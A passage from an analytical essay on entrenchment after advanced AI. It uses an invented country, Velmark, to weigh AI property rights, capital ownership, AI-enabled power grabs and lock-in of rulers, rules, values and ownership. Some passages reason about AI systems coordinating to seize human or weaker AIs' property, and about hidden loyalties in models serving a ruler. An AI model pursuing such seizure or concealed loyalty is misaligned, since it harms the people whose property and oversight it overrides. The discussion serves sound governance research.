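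Filan objects that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things, whereas AI systems could take it only from those who do no useful work. Assadi replies that a useful AI system may later become obsolete, and would then want the law to protect its savings. He adds that even the most advanced systems, which had no such fear, might avoid taking human property in case less advanced systems went on strike. Filan answers that the advanced systems could seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves, which would make conquest more tempting than it is among people. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might destroy their computers first, but he agrees that this is an open question.

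Filan also notes that people kill pigs, even though this sets a bad example for any AI that might one day have power over people. Assadi replies that most people have never considered how AI might treat them, and that pigs can't take part in a system of mutual rights. People, he argues, can at least understand an offer and keep a bargain. He compares them to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man could never understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't take his cart.

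Assadi accepts that his argument would fail in three situations. A single AI system might become powerful enough not to need anyone else. A group of systems might coordinate so well that they could respect one another's property and take everyone else's. Or AI systems might agree to respect only AI property. He considers the third less likely if AI systems have legal rights, because they would have less reason to see people as a common enemy. He thinks the British conquest of Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. There, a far more powerful society suddenly met people with whom it shared no legal system.

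The case for AI property is therefore strongest if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. Assadi put the chance of a rapid, software-driven takeoff at 5–10%. He expected gradual change partly because the best models of late 2025 still struggled to book flights, but evidence of that kind goes out of date quickly.

Another difficulty is that developers would have to give AI systems the right to keep their wages. Assadi expects companies to train systems that willingly hand over much of what they earn. Filan points out that a company able to do this could probably also train its systems to leave people alone, so property rights would add little. Assadi answers that later generations of AI may drift from the values their makers intended, and that property rights would matter most then.

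Even if the plan works, it protects property rules better than it protects people's share of wealth. thezvi argues that AI systems would end up with all the capital because they would be the best investors. Suppose people start with 99% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow at 5% a year, while the AI systems' 1% grows at 10%. With continuous compounding, people own 40% of the wealth after a century and less than half a percent after two. By then people are about 22,000 times as rich as when they started, and nobody has stolen anything from them, but the AI systems could outspend them in any political contest.

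### Who controls the capital

Governments could instead give people more secure claims on what the machines produce. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives individuals. The table adapts their ranking to show what people would still need from the state.

| Arrangement | What each person has | What each person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners' goodwill |
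| Basic income | A vote | A state that keeps taxing owners and paying everyone |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote in a state that owns shares | A state that keeps paying out the dividends |
| Personal capital | Their own shares | A state that enforces shareholders' rights |
| Personal capital with shut-off devices | Shares, and a switch that can stop or destroy some machines | A state that doesn't seize or disable the devices |

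A sovereign wealth fund, which holds investments on behalf of the public, is better than a basic income if companies might move abroad. The fund would still receive dividends after a move, whereas the government might no longer be able to tax the companies. But the fund gives people little extra protection from their own government, which could stop paying dividends almost as easily as it could stop paying a basic income. Personal capital would protect them more, because the state would have to take property from millions of shareholders instead of cancelling a payment. However, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge, a democratically run fund might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would.

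Shut-off devices would let people stop machines much as workers can now stop work by striking. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound cartoonish and that devices able to destroy vital infrastructure would be extremely dangerous if done wrong. They include it mainly to show the upper limit of the control people could have.

The devices would also share a weakness of strikes. Somebody who stops his own machine loses its income at once, while any concession from the government benefits everybody, so each person would prefer others to act. The workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model don't spend money on politics for the same reason. A union that could get all its members to act together would make the threat more believable, but a state with a machine army might still confiscate the switches one house at a time.

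Ownership could also become concentrated again if people sold their shares. Trammell and Ho say the state might restrict such sales. They also consider giving people cash and letting them buy whatever capital they want. One objection is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widespread ownership also protects other people by making it harder for a few to dominate everyone, and individuals might not consider this when deciding what to buy.

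### From secure rulers to fixed laws and values

In MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity, entrenched rulers can lead to entrenched rules, since a group may secure its own position first and fix particular laws later. In Velmark, the president might first replace his guards with machines that obey him. He could then dismiss the judges who interpret the constitution and have AI systems enforce his version of it. Once he controlled the courts and schools, he could decide what children learn, and eventually what values new AI systems have.

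Each step would make the next one easier, but a ruler might not take them all. A president who can change any law has little reason to make laws hard to change, because that would limit him too. Nazarbayev replaced Kazakhstan's constitution twice while in power. A ruler has more reason to make laws hard to change when he starts to worry about his successors, or when his supporters demand a promise he can't later break. A ruler's security is therefore better evidence that he will be able to choose the laws than that they will last.

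Entrenched rulers may take longer to entrench values, because a decree doesn't immediately change what people believe. East Germans still differed from West Germans in their views of the state decades after reunification. Ten secure years would probably be enough for Velmark's president to rewrite the constitution, but might not be enough to change what adults believe. Anyone trying to stop the sequence would have the best chance before the president gained control of the courts and of AI training.

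### One controller in place of soldiers, officials and workers

Soldiers, officials and the workers whose output the government taxes can refuse to cooperate with a ruler, and AI could replace all of them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* considers AI companies whose systems could gather enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power.

Suppose a seizure of power in Velmark needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, and each group independently has a 40% chance of going along. The seizure then has about a 6% chance of success. If one company supplies the AI systems that do all three jobs, and that company has a 40% chance of going along, the chance of success rises to 40%. The real difference might be smaller, since soldiers and officials watch one another before they decide, but a single controller would still remove several opportunities to refuse.

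The same concentration would make the four kinds of entrenchment harder to separate, because whoever controlled the systems could command the army, interpret the law, run the factories and advise the voters. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more generally that AI able to replace labour would reduce the incentive to care about people and make existing powers more effective and entrenched.

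Using several suppliers would help only if they were independent of one another. If Velmark bought its military AI from one company and its administrative AI from another, but both companies had built on the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect both systems. An assessor should therefore check which model each system is built on, as well as which company supplies it.

### How well money buys political power

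People who are powerful in one way may be weak in another. A general can't always make himself popular, and a rich merchant may have no soldiers. Economic, political and ideological power can each help someone gain the others, but how much they help depends on who resists.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 give some evidence. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million to influence who would regulate them. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Their groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost.

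This is good evidence that money doesn't reliably win elections when many voters dislike its source, but weaker evidence that money had no effect, since the groups' candidates might have lost by more without it. Primaries may also be easier to influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two leading AI networks, which favoured different approaches to regulation, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI and who lost his primary.

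The companies could also have spent far more, since the $250 million is about 0.3% of what Anthropic alone raised in its public offering that month. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite spends more when it has more to gain, so a serious threat to tax AI capital might prompt much more spending than the 2026 elections did.

Owners can also influence government without going through elections. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by thezvi, says that the rich may also pay bribes for pardons or buy news media. He says some technology billionaires now do such things, though he thinks this is still rare. Carvalho describes a more direct method. If a country's businesses all depended on a few AI companies, those companies could cut off access to essential systems, which would work like a national strike. A government that could switch suppliers within a week would have much less to fear than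 one that needed five years.

### Safeguards that entrench something else

Stronger voting rights can lead an elite to spend more on ending democracy, because it loses more under democratic rule. In the version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model where the elite fully offsets the vote, a larger democratic advantage makes elite rule more likely, until the advantage is large enough for democracy to become permanent. The proof establishes the direction of this effect but not its size. If the vote in Velmark became twice as valuable to the workers, each elite family would have to spend another 2,000 crowns a year to offset the increase. That is far less than the 450,000 it gains from low wages, so the danger would probably be small there. Reformers could still reduce the danger by limiting political spending at the same time.

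Giving AI systems property rights might protect people from theft, but it might also make the systems' own growing share of wealth just as hard to take away. If the systems then used that wealth to gain political power, a measure meant to entrench a rule would also have helped determine who rules. A government could cap how much AI systems may own, but if the systems expected the cap to tighten, they would have less reason to defend the law protecting property.

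A sovereign wealth fund spreads the income from capital, but it also gives the government control of a large part of the economy. If most Velmarkers lived on its dividends, a president could threaten to cut off any district that voted against him. Paying everyone the same amount under a rule he couldn't change would remove that threat, but it would also make it harder for a later parliament to give more to people who needed it.

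If nobody could sell their personal capital, the richest couldn't buy everyone else's shares. The ban would also preserve the original distribution, including any unfairness in it, and leave out people who were born or immigrated later. Velmark could give each newcomer a new share, but this would dilute existing holdings, and the current owners might vote against it.

Splitting the army's AI among several companies would make it harder for any one of them to seize power. The companies would then have a guaranteed income and a strong interest in keeping it, and they might use the money to stop parliament from ending the arrangement. Velmark could reopen the contracts every few years, but it would need officials who could inspect and replace the systems without help from the companies that built them.

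## Deciding which kind of entrenchment matters most

A safeguard against one kind of entrenchment can cause another, so Velmark's reformers may have to choose. Suppose they have enough support for only one reform. They could split up the army's AI so that no president controls all of it, open the schools to rival creeds, write guaranteed elections into the constitution, or divide the coffee land among the villagers. Their choice should depend partly on how likely each kind of entrenchment is and how easily they could prevent it. It should also depend on what makes entrenchment bad, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

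### Values first

MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that the persistence of values is "much more important than whether some particular individual or regime persists". Values determine what people do with power and resources. If Velmark had fifty presidents in a thousand years and all of them thought foreigners' suffering didn't matter, foreigners would gain little from the changes of president. They would gain far more if a single immortal president came to think their suffering did matter.

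In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, a society could be rich, peaceful and free, and still lose most of what it might have had because it held one mistaken value. For example, designers might create digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain, even though their servitude is bad. Past moral progress often came about because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. These minds wouldn't do that, and neither do the roughly 200 million chickens that people kill every day. Elections and widespread ownership do little for beings who can't vote or own anything unless somebody with power already cares about them.

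The main reply is that rulers choose which values last and, as MacAskill argues, the people who seize power may be unusually cruel. Anyone who cares most about values has a strong reason to keep such people out of power. This is compatible with MacAskill's view, because he is ranking what ultimately matters, and preventing a dictatorship may be the best way to protect it. But values can become fixed without a dictator. If all Velmark's parents chose to have children who shared their creed, splitting up the army's AI wouldn't stop that creed from becoming fixed.

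### Concentrated power first

80,000 Hours rates extreme concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems, although it ranks a takeover by AI systems higher. Hadshar, who wrote its profile of the problem, gives a fair amount of weight to the common-sense view that it is wrong to hand the future to a few people. She also argues that democracy usually stops small groups of extremists from committing atrocities, because a large part of the population has to support the government's general direction. The Khmer Rouge faced no such check and murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

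Even rulers who started with good intentions might abandon other people's interests when those interests became inconvenient, because strikes and uprisings would no longer threaten their rule. A small ruling group might also never question its morality. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak opposes putting any single entity in charge, including a benevolent AI that looks after people as a parent would. He thinks no AI model's personality, however good, can replace the democratic process. He credits the United States' 250 years of success to its checks and balances rather than to saintly or brilliant presidents. One country's history is weak evidence for this, since the United States has had many other advantages.

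A concentrated power might, however, have good aims. Hadshar considers whether someone competent might reluctantly take control to stop a race to build unsafe AI. A single developer would have less reason to neglect safety, and a world with one dominant country would have no great-power wars. Rulers who were certain to stay in power would no longer need to jail their critics. She doesn't find these arguments particularly compelling. Secure rulers might still torture people out of spite or fanaticism, and the struggle to become the only power could be more dangerous than the competition it ended.

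A ruler who owned almost everything could at least make everyone else rich at little cost to himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill give some evidence on whether he would. The world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Billionaires aren't dictators, and some plan to give more later, but the figures suggest that people often give away little even when they could easily afford more.

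### Rules first

In *From the archives*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asks how to design a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thought that political theorists from Plato to Marx had been wrong to ask who should rule.

Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, divides states into those where people can remove the government without bloodshed and those where they can't. If they can, he says, it doesn't matter who rules, because a government that voters can dismiss has a strong incentive to keep them content. A government that people can't easily remove loses this incentive. This weakens the hope that a perfectly secure ruler would be gentle, because although he would have less reason to jail his critics, he would also have less reason to listen to them.

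Popper defended democracy because he was certain that dictatorship is evil. He thought the goodness of democracy was open to doubt, and he didn't think that majorities are usually right. His view is attractive to anyone who is unsure which values are correct, because voters can remove a government that makes a serious mistake without first agreeing on a complete theory of what is good.

In Velmark, Popper would still entrench one rule, the voters' right to dismiss the government, and let voters change almost everything else. Many constitutions let a majority of two thirds or three quarters change their basic provisions, so a large enough majority could vote to end democracy. Popper thought no majority, however large, should have that power.

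Popper also cared whether voters could use this right in practice. He opposed proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, partly because a party that loses its majority can often stay in office by forming a coalition with a smaller one. Many governments have lost power under proportional representation, so the objection seems too strong as a general rule. But it gives assessors a reason to check whether governments that lose elections leave office.

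The usual objection is that a bad majority can get its way through fair procedures. If most Velmarkers want to suppress a religious minority, they can dismiss every government that protects it. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points to a different problem, which is that voters may remove the people who believe in democracy. Popper's protected rule would forbid their successors to abolish elections, but somebody would have to enforce it.

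The rule could also survive without doing much good. If a past government had designed most of Velmark's citizens to approve of the ruling party, the citizens could keep the right to dismiss it for a million years and never use it. Anyone who puts rules first therefore needs to care how voters form their values, even without a view about which values are best.

### Ownership first

In a note on his essay with Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably end up controlling all the galaxies, and called this a problem without an obvious solution. The essay is more cautious, and recommends its tax on capital "if one wants to limit inequality". But according to thezvi, Patel later emphasised that inequality itself is the problem. On this view, it would be hard to justify letting Larry Page's heirs own galaxies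 even if everyone else had an income of $10 million a year.

The essay gives some support for this position. People often defend large fortunes as a reward for hard work or an incentive to start companies. Trammell and Patel point out that neither defence would apply after full automation, when income would have almost nothing to do with merit. They also cite Piketty's observation that people consider inequality from inherited capital less just than inequality from work. If the owners did nothing to earn their galaxies and nobody else benefits from their ownership, it is reasonable to ask why they should keep them.

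thezvi replies that vast inequality would be fine as long as everyone else was secure. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing for himself and his loved ones, even if other people owned galaxies, and he asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy anyway. He also cites a review of many studies in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. That is weak evidence about a world in which a few families own nearly everything and nobody else can earn a wage.

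In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone already has every material thing they want. He thinks the worry is about relative standing. Growing up in a small town in Wisconsin, he felt that his first flight gave him status because many of his friends had never flown. Social media now lets people compare themselves with strangers on private jets. He suggests that rich people moving to other galaxies might even help, because nobody would see them.

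Thompson's reply answers objections based on envy, but people can object to an unfair distribution without envying anyone. A Velmarker who has plenty of land may still think it wrong that sixty families own most of the country.

thezvi takes the danger to politics more seriously, and calls Paul Graham's worry about the rich buying political power the good counterargument. One of his readers adds that researchers who study inequality and happiness are measuring the wrong thing. They should ask whether very unequal societies stay stable enough to protect anyone's property, including the modest fortunes thezvi would be content with.

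Trammell and Patel also worry about power. They say that only redistributing capital itself would keep "real power" widely distributed, and that spreading power is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Without that reason, they argue, the state might as well own everything and share the income equally.

We can find out which objection someone holds by asking whether they would still object if the rich could never influence the government. Patel apparently would, and thezvi wouldn't. For people who agree with thezvi, the priority is to prevent entrenched rulers, and limiting fortunes is one way to do that.

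### How bad an outcome is, and how long it lasts

How long an arrangement lasts does not determine how bad it is while it lasts. The table gives invented figures for four arrangements in Velmark. A loss of 100 points would mean destroying everything good in people's lives for a year. The hazard is the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year. If it stays constant, the arrangement lasts on average for one year divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 25% means four years and a hazard of 0.1% means a thousand.

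| Arrangement | Loss per year | Yearly hazard | Expected loss in first 10 years | Expected loss over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A murderous junta | 50 | 25% | about 190 | 200 |
| A creed that forbids a useful medicine | 1 | 0.1% | about 10 | 1,000 |
| A national anthem nobody may change | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| A murderous dictator with a machine army | 50 | 0.1% | about 500 | 50,000 |

The anthem would rank as the greatest worry on hazard alone, and yearly loss alone would not separate the junta from the dictator. The ranking also depends on the time period. The junta does about 19 times as much damage as the creed in the first ten years, but the creed does five times as much as the junta over all time. This helps explain why MacAskill, who is concerned with the very distant future, gives more weight to lasting values than someone worried about the next few decades would.

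The last column assumes that a small loss to many generations is worse than mass murder if the total is larger, and that the hazard stays the same for thousands of years. Many people would question both assumptions. "Reversible" also has a limited meaning here, since the Khmer Rouge lost power after about four years but their killings could not be undone.

Making an arrangement permanent is risky because people may be wrong about what is good, although permanence makes a good arrangement more valuable. MacAskill notes that it might seem reckless not to lock in your values if you fear that fascists could take over later. But suppose Velmark's founders think a creed has a 90% chance of improving life by 1 point a year and a 10% chance of making it worse by 20 points. If they make the creed permanent, the expected loss is 1.1 points a year, even though the creed is probably good. If later generations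 can recognise the harm and drop the creed, they can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the loss.

### The benevolent dictator

If a dictator were certain to keep everybody in Velmark safe, healthy and rich forever, people who value political power only for its results would see no further need to have any, as 80,000 Hours notes in its profile. Others think that having a say in government is valuable in itself, and that losing it would be an injustice however well the dictator ruled.

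Popper is in the second group. He argues that even a benevolent dictator would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and therefore of their human rights and duties. Someone who agrees with Popper will put rulers or rules first, however strong the evidence of the dictator's good character. People who care only about results may also oppose the dictator, because nobody can guarantee that he will stay benevolent, but they should become less opposed as the evidence of his good character improves.

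Who rules would matter less if everyone who thought carefully enough reached the correct moral view and acted on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a surprising number of people who read drafts of their Forethought essay expected this, and thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it, partly because people may know what is right and still not do it. Many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. Even if moral beliefs always motivated people, a dictator might avoid learning anything that would require him to give up what he wanted. Superintelligent advisers might not help either, since politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

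If reflection leads people to different values, the choice of ruler could determine which values shape the future. Someone who thinks the lock-in of values matters most would then have even more reason to prevent one person from taking power, unless that ruler shared their values.

### Trade between moral views

People who never agree may still be able to make a deal. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares this to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch and would both be better off if they swapped. People with different moral views can also make trades that each of them thinks improve the world. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter.

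The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the idea to groups competing for power. Suppose two factions in Velmark each have a 50% chance of winning complete control, and the loser gets nothing it wants. A compromise that gave each faction 80% of what it wanted would be better for both than the gamble.

The gains could be enormous in space. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. If the majority got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got all the other galaxies within reach, each group would have almost everything it hoped for. The utilitarians would also have an answer to thezvi's question about the Andromeda galaxy, because they would want to fill it with happy beings.

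If such deals are possible, a moral view can have influence without winning, as long as its supporters have something to trade. This changes the case for putting values first, because the best way to give good values some influence may be to spread power and ownership widely. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view. If ten people picked at random controlled everything, the chance that any of them held it would be only about 1%. If ten thousand did, at least one of them would almost certainly hold it. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and MacAskill's view of would-be dictators suggests that the chance for a small group would be even lower.

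Trade also gives people a reason to care about ownership even if everyone is comfortable. A Velmarker with $10 million a year and no star systems could live very well, but she would have little to offer in a negotiation over how people use the galaxies.

Some views leave little room for a deal. If two groups both think that every additional galaxy matters as much as the last, and want to fill them with different things, any galaxy one group gains is a loss for the other. They might still find a use that suits both, as when a group that values happiness and another that values wisdom could create beings who have plenty of each. But two religions that care equally about worship and disagree about which god to worship may find it harder to make a deal with each other than with an environmentalist.

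Threats are a more serious danger. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The animal lover would then be worse off than if the two had never been able to bargain. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied this problem in depth, and they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

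A majority could also make trade impossible by banning something that only a minority wants. If Velmark's parliament banned the utilitarians' project in every galaxy, the utilitarians would have nothing to buy. People who want to keep trade possible therefore need rules that limit what majorities can forbid, as well as several independent owners and rulers.

AGI-enforced treaties could help groups trade when they don't trust each other, but such a treaty would bind Velmark's factions even if both later changed their minds. The factions could agree to renegotiate every thousand years, but the weaker one might refuse, because by then the stronger one could have grown powerful enough to demand everything.

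## Three worked assessments

Before Velmark's factions sign a treaty that may outlast them, they need to know which features it would fix, for how long, and who could still undo it. The three invented futures below include enough detail to answer those questions.

Each table lists one specific feature for each of the four kinds of lock-in. The hazards are assumptions, kept constant from year to year for simplicity. The last column describes what would happen to each feature if the most fragile of the other three (the one with the highest hazard) ended.

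### A president who doesn't age

In the first future, medicine has stopped Velmark's president from ageing, and machines that obey him personally have replaced the army and police. He holds no elections, but newspapers attack his policies, teachers argue in public about national unity, and people buy and sell land without asking him. The country has two well-armed neighbours.

| | Exact feature | Yearly hazard and half-life | Who could still change it | If the most fragile of the others ended |
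|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | This president makes the final decisions | 0.2%, 346 years | The president, an invader, or anyone who can secretly alter the machines | If the sixty families lost their land, he would hardly notice, because he doesn't need their money |
| Rules | The law lets anyone criticise the government in print | 2%, 34 years | The president, by decree | If the families lost their land, some newspapers would lose their backers, but the law would stay |
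| Values | Most Velmarkers believe in national unity | 1%, 69 years | Velmarkers, by argument, or the president, through the schools | If the families lost their land, the belief would probably stay |
| Ownership | The sixty families own over half the coffee land | 3%, 23 years | The families, by selling, or the president, by decree | If he banned criticism, nobody could object in print when he took the land |

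The president's 0.2% is 0.1% for machines that fail or turn out to obey somebody else, 0.05% for invasion, and 0.05% for abdication or a fatal accident. The 2% for the law on criticism assumes a 1.9% chance that he repeals it and a 0.1% chance that he loses power and his successor repeals it. The 1% for the creed is a guess for a belief that families and churches also teach. For the coffee land, 2% is for sales and losses by careless heirs, and 1% is for confiscation.

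A ruler who expects to be in power for centuries could be less likely to confiscate property. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that economies grew more slowly when the dictator had less time ahead of him. A president who expects a long rule therefore has a reason to leave productive estates alone. However, the study measured growth, and none of its dictators was ageless, so it is only indirect evidence about how such a president would treat property.

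The president's own hazard is the most doubtful number in the table. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research that attributes about a third of exits from power in autocracies to coups. If an ordinary dictator has an 8% yearly chance of losing power, 2 percentage points of it from ageing, then removing ageing and coups would leave about 3.3%, which gives a half-life of only 20 years. The hazard would fall to 0.2% only if the machines also prevented nearly every revolt, forced resignation and invasion. Loyal troops may not be enough to stop an invasion. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war.

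Opponents might also become more willing to rebel. *Alternation through Death* (2018) found that older dictators were less likely to face violent rebellion, based on data from 160 countries between 1960 and 2008. It suggests that opponents of an old dictator can simply wait for him to die. Alternatively, dictators who reach old age may be the ones who were secure all along. If the first explanation is right, a president whose machine army is not yet ready takes a serious risk by announcing that he has stopped ageing.

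Even with a finished machine army, he still has to trust somebody. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators have usually chosen loyal subordinates over able ones, because able generals are the best placed to start a coup. AI could let a dictator watch his subordinates more closely or replace them. Gunitsky begins with a story by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king has his body extended through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his dreams conspire against him. In Velmark, the equivalent would be the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

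If the president's hazard were ten times as high, at 2%, his chance of ruling for another century would fall from 82% to 13%. That would change the assessment, because he would then be a fairly familiar kind of long-lived dictator.

With the original figures, his rule is entrenched but not permanent, and he is the only person inside Velmark who can lawfully end it. Ordinary Velmarkers can change the creed and who owns the coffee land as long as he doesn't interfere. Criticism of the government is legal only while he allows it.

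All these hazards apply only once such a ruler is in place. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The figure is based largely on gut estimates, and it covers control of the whole world, which is harder to get than control of Velmark.

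### A constitution enforced by machines

In the second future, AI systems command Velmark's army and police and enforce a short liberal constitution. Every citizen may vote, elections take place every four years, nobody serves more than two terms, and people can publish what they like. Voters can amend any clause if three quarters of them agree in two votes, ten years apart. A restarted copy of the original AI system decides what the clauses mean. When the founders wrote "every citizen", hardly anybody thought the phrase included digital minds.

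| | Exact feature | Yearly hazard and half-life | Who could still change it | If the most fragile of the others ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | The present governing party holds office | 16%, 4 years | Voters | If most voters came to want votes for digital minds, the party would have to follow them or risk defeat |
| Rules | Machines enforce elections, honest counts and term limits | 0.05%, 1,386 years | Three quarters of voters, twice, or anyone who can alter the machines | If the government fell, the rules would continue as intended |
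| Values | Most citizens think digital minds should not vote | 2%, 34 years | Citizens, by argument | If the government fell, the new one might argue for a different view |
| Ownership | The richest tenth own over half the country's capital | 1%, 69 years | Parliament, by taxing, or the owners, by spending | If the government fell, the new one might tax capital more heavily |

The 16% comes from assuming that the governing party has an even chance of losing each election. Its actual chance of losing power is close to zero between elections and 50% on election day. The 0.05% for the rules is made up of 0.02% for lawful repeal, 0.02% for a hidden flaw in the AI systems and 0.01% for an attack from abroad. The 2% for opinion on digital minds is a guess about how fast moral views change in open debate. The 1% for ownership is also a guess, and South Africa's experience after apartheid is a reason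 not to make it much higher.

If the rules' hazard were ten times as high, at 0.5%, their chance of lasting a century would fall from 95% to 61%. They would still be the most durable of the four features, and a Velmarker planning her own life could still expect elections to continue. But their chance of lasting a thousand years would fall from 61% to less than 1%, so the verdict would hold for this century but not for the millennium.

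*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that a central interpreter is a single point of failure and suggests having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. Like a vote among copies, this wouldn't catch a mistake that all the interpreters shared.

Lawful repeal might also be harder than the voting threshold alone would make it. Stead and Hobbs list dependence on technology as one way power becomes entrenched, because a society may be unable to function without its AI systems or may have lost the alternatives. If nobody in Velmark remembers how to run a police force, voters may keep a system that most of them dislike.

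Suppose that after forty years, 60% of Velmarkers think digital minds should vote, and they elect a party that promises it. The original system rules that "citizen" means what the founders meant, and an amendment needs 75%. The rulers and the majority's values have both changed, but digital minds still can't vote.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this kind of conflict could occur on a large scale by 2050, with AI systems built around the values of 2026 working against what people have come to want. That assumes nobody updates the systems, but AI companies now revise their models' instructions often. The danger is much greater in Velmark, where part of the machines' purpose is to prevent easy revision.

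There is also a case for making liberal institutions last. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares people who now want a radical break with Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation was concentrating wealth and power but wrongly predicted a crisis. In LawAI's account, liberal institutions steered the industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. But those institutions changed a great deal. In Marx's time, most liberal states denied the vote to most adults, and machines that enforced the electoral laws of 1850 would have kept it that way. So the example better supports preserving people's ability to reform liberal institutions than preserving any one version of them.

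One safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years, and Jefferson wanted a limit of 19. The agreements that set up Intelsat, an international satellite network, were temporary at first, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If Velmark's voters had a 5% chance of letting the constitution lapse at each 20-year renewal, its yearly hazard would rise to about 0.31% and its half-life would fall to about 226 years. The shorter half-life could be an improvement, because most of the added risk would come from the voters' own decisions.

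Velmark's enforced rules are close to permanent for anyone now alive, but its government, its citizens' moral views and its distribution of wealth can still change. The meaning of "citizen" can change only if the original system allows it or, failing that, if the quarter or so of voters who can block an amendment allow it.

### An auction of star systems

In the third future, Velmark belongs to a world federation with an elected government. The government auctions permanent titles to 100,000 star systems and spends the money on public services. Ten bidders buy more than half. Their probes arrive, and defending a star system turns out to be far easier than capturing one. Owners may sell their titles or leave them to anyone they like.

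| | Exact feature | Yearly hazard and half-life | Who could still change it | If the most fragile of the others ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | The present party governs the federation | 16%, 4 years | Voters | If most voters came to think the auction unfair, the party might lose office |
| Rules | Federal law recognises the auctioned titles | 2%, 34 years | Any later parliament | If the government fell, the new one might repeal the law |
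| Values | Most voters think the auction was fair | 5%, 14 years | Voters, by argument | If the government fell, the new one might publish evidence against the auction |
| Ownership | The ten buyers, or heirs they choose, hold over half the systems | 0.01%, about 6,900 years | The owners, or anyone who invents a way to take a star system | If the government fell, the owners would keep everything |

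The figure for the government is the same as in the second future. The figures for the law and public opinion assume that both are ordinary political questions, on which opinion usually changes first. Each year, ownership has a 0.005% chance of ending through sales or gifts and a 0.005% chance of ending because somebody invents a suitable weapon. Natural disasters add almost nothing. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that the natural existential risk to humanity this century is about one in 10,000, or roughly one in a million a year, and a disaster on Earth wouldn't affect the other star systems.

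If the chance of such a weapon were ten times as high, the total hazard would be 0.055% a year and the half-life about 1,260 years. The chance that the ten keep their majority for a century would fall only from 99% to 95%, so the verdict wouldn't change for anyone voting today. The chance that they keep it for ten thousand years would fall from 37% to 0.4%, which matters greatly for the future of the galaxy.

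Voters can replace the government, change their minds about the auction and repeal the law behind it, but the ten buyers will still own the stars. Rulers, values and rules therefore remain open to change, while ownership can change only if the owners choose to sell or give away their stars, which they can do at any time.

These figures also hold only if property rights survive the arrival of advanced AI, an assumption that a commenter on *On owning galaxies* defends only as one scenario among many. Someone who thought the property titles had only a 50% chance of being honoured at all would have to halve every probability of the ten keeping their stars.

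A similar proposal has already caused a dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan's epilogue, people can sell their claims on space. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to this because it turns wealth from before AGI into permanent ownership of galaxies. It compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

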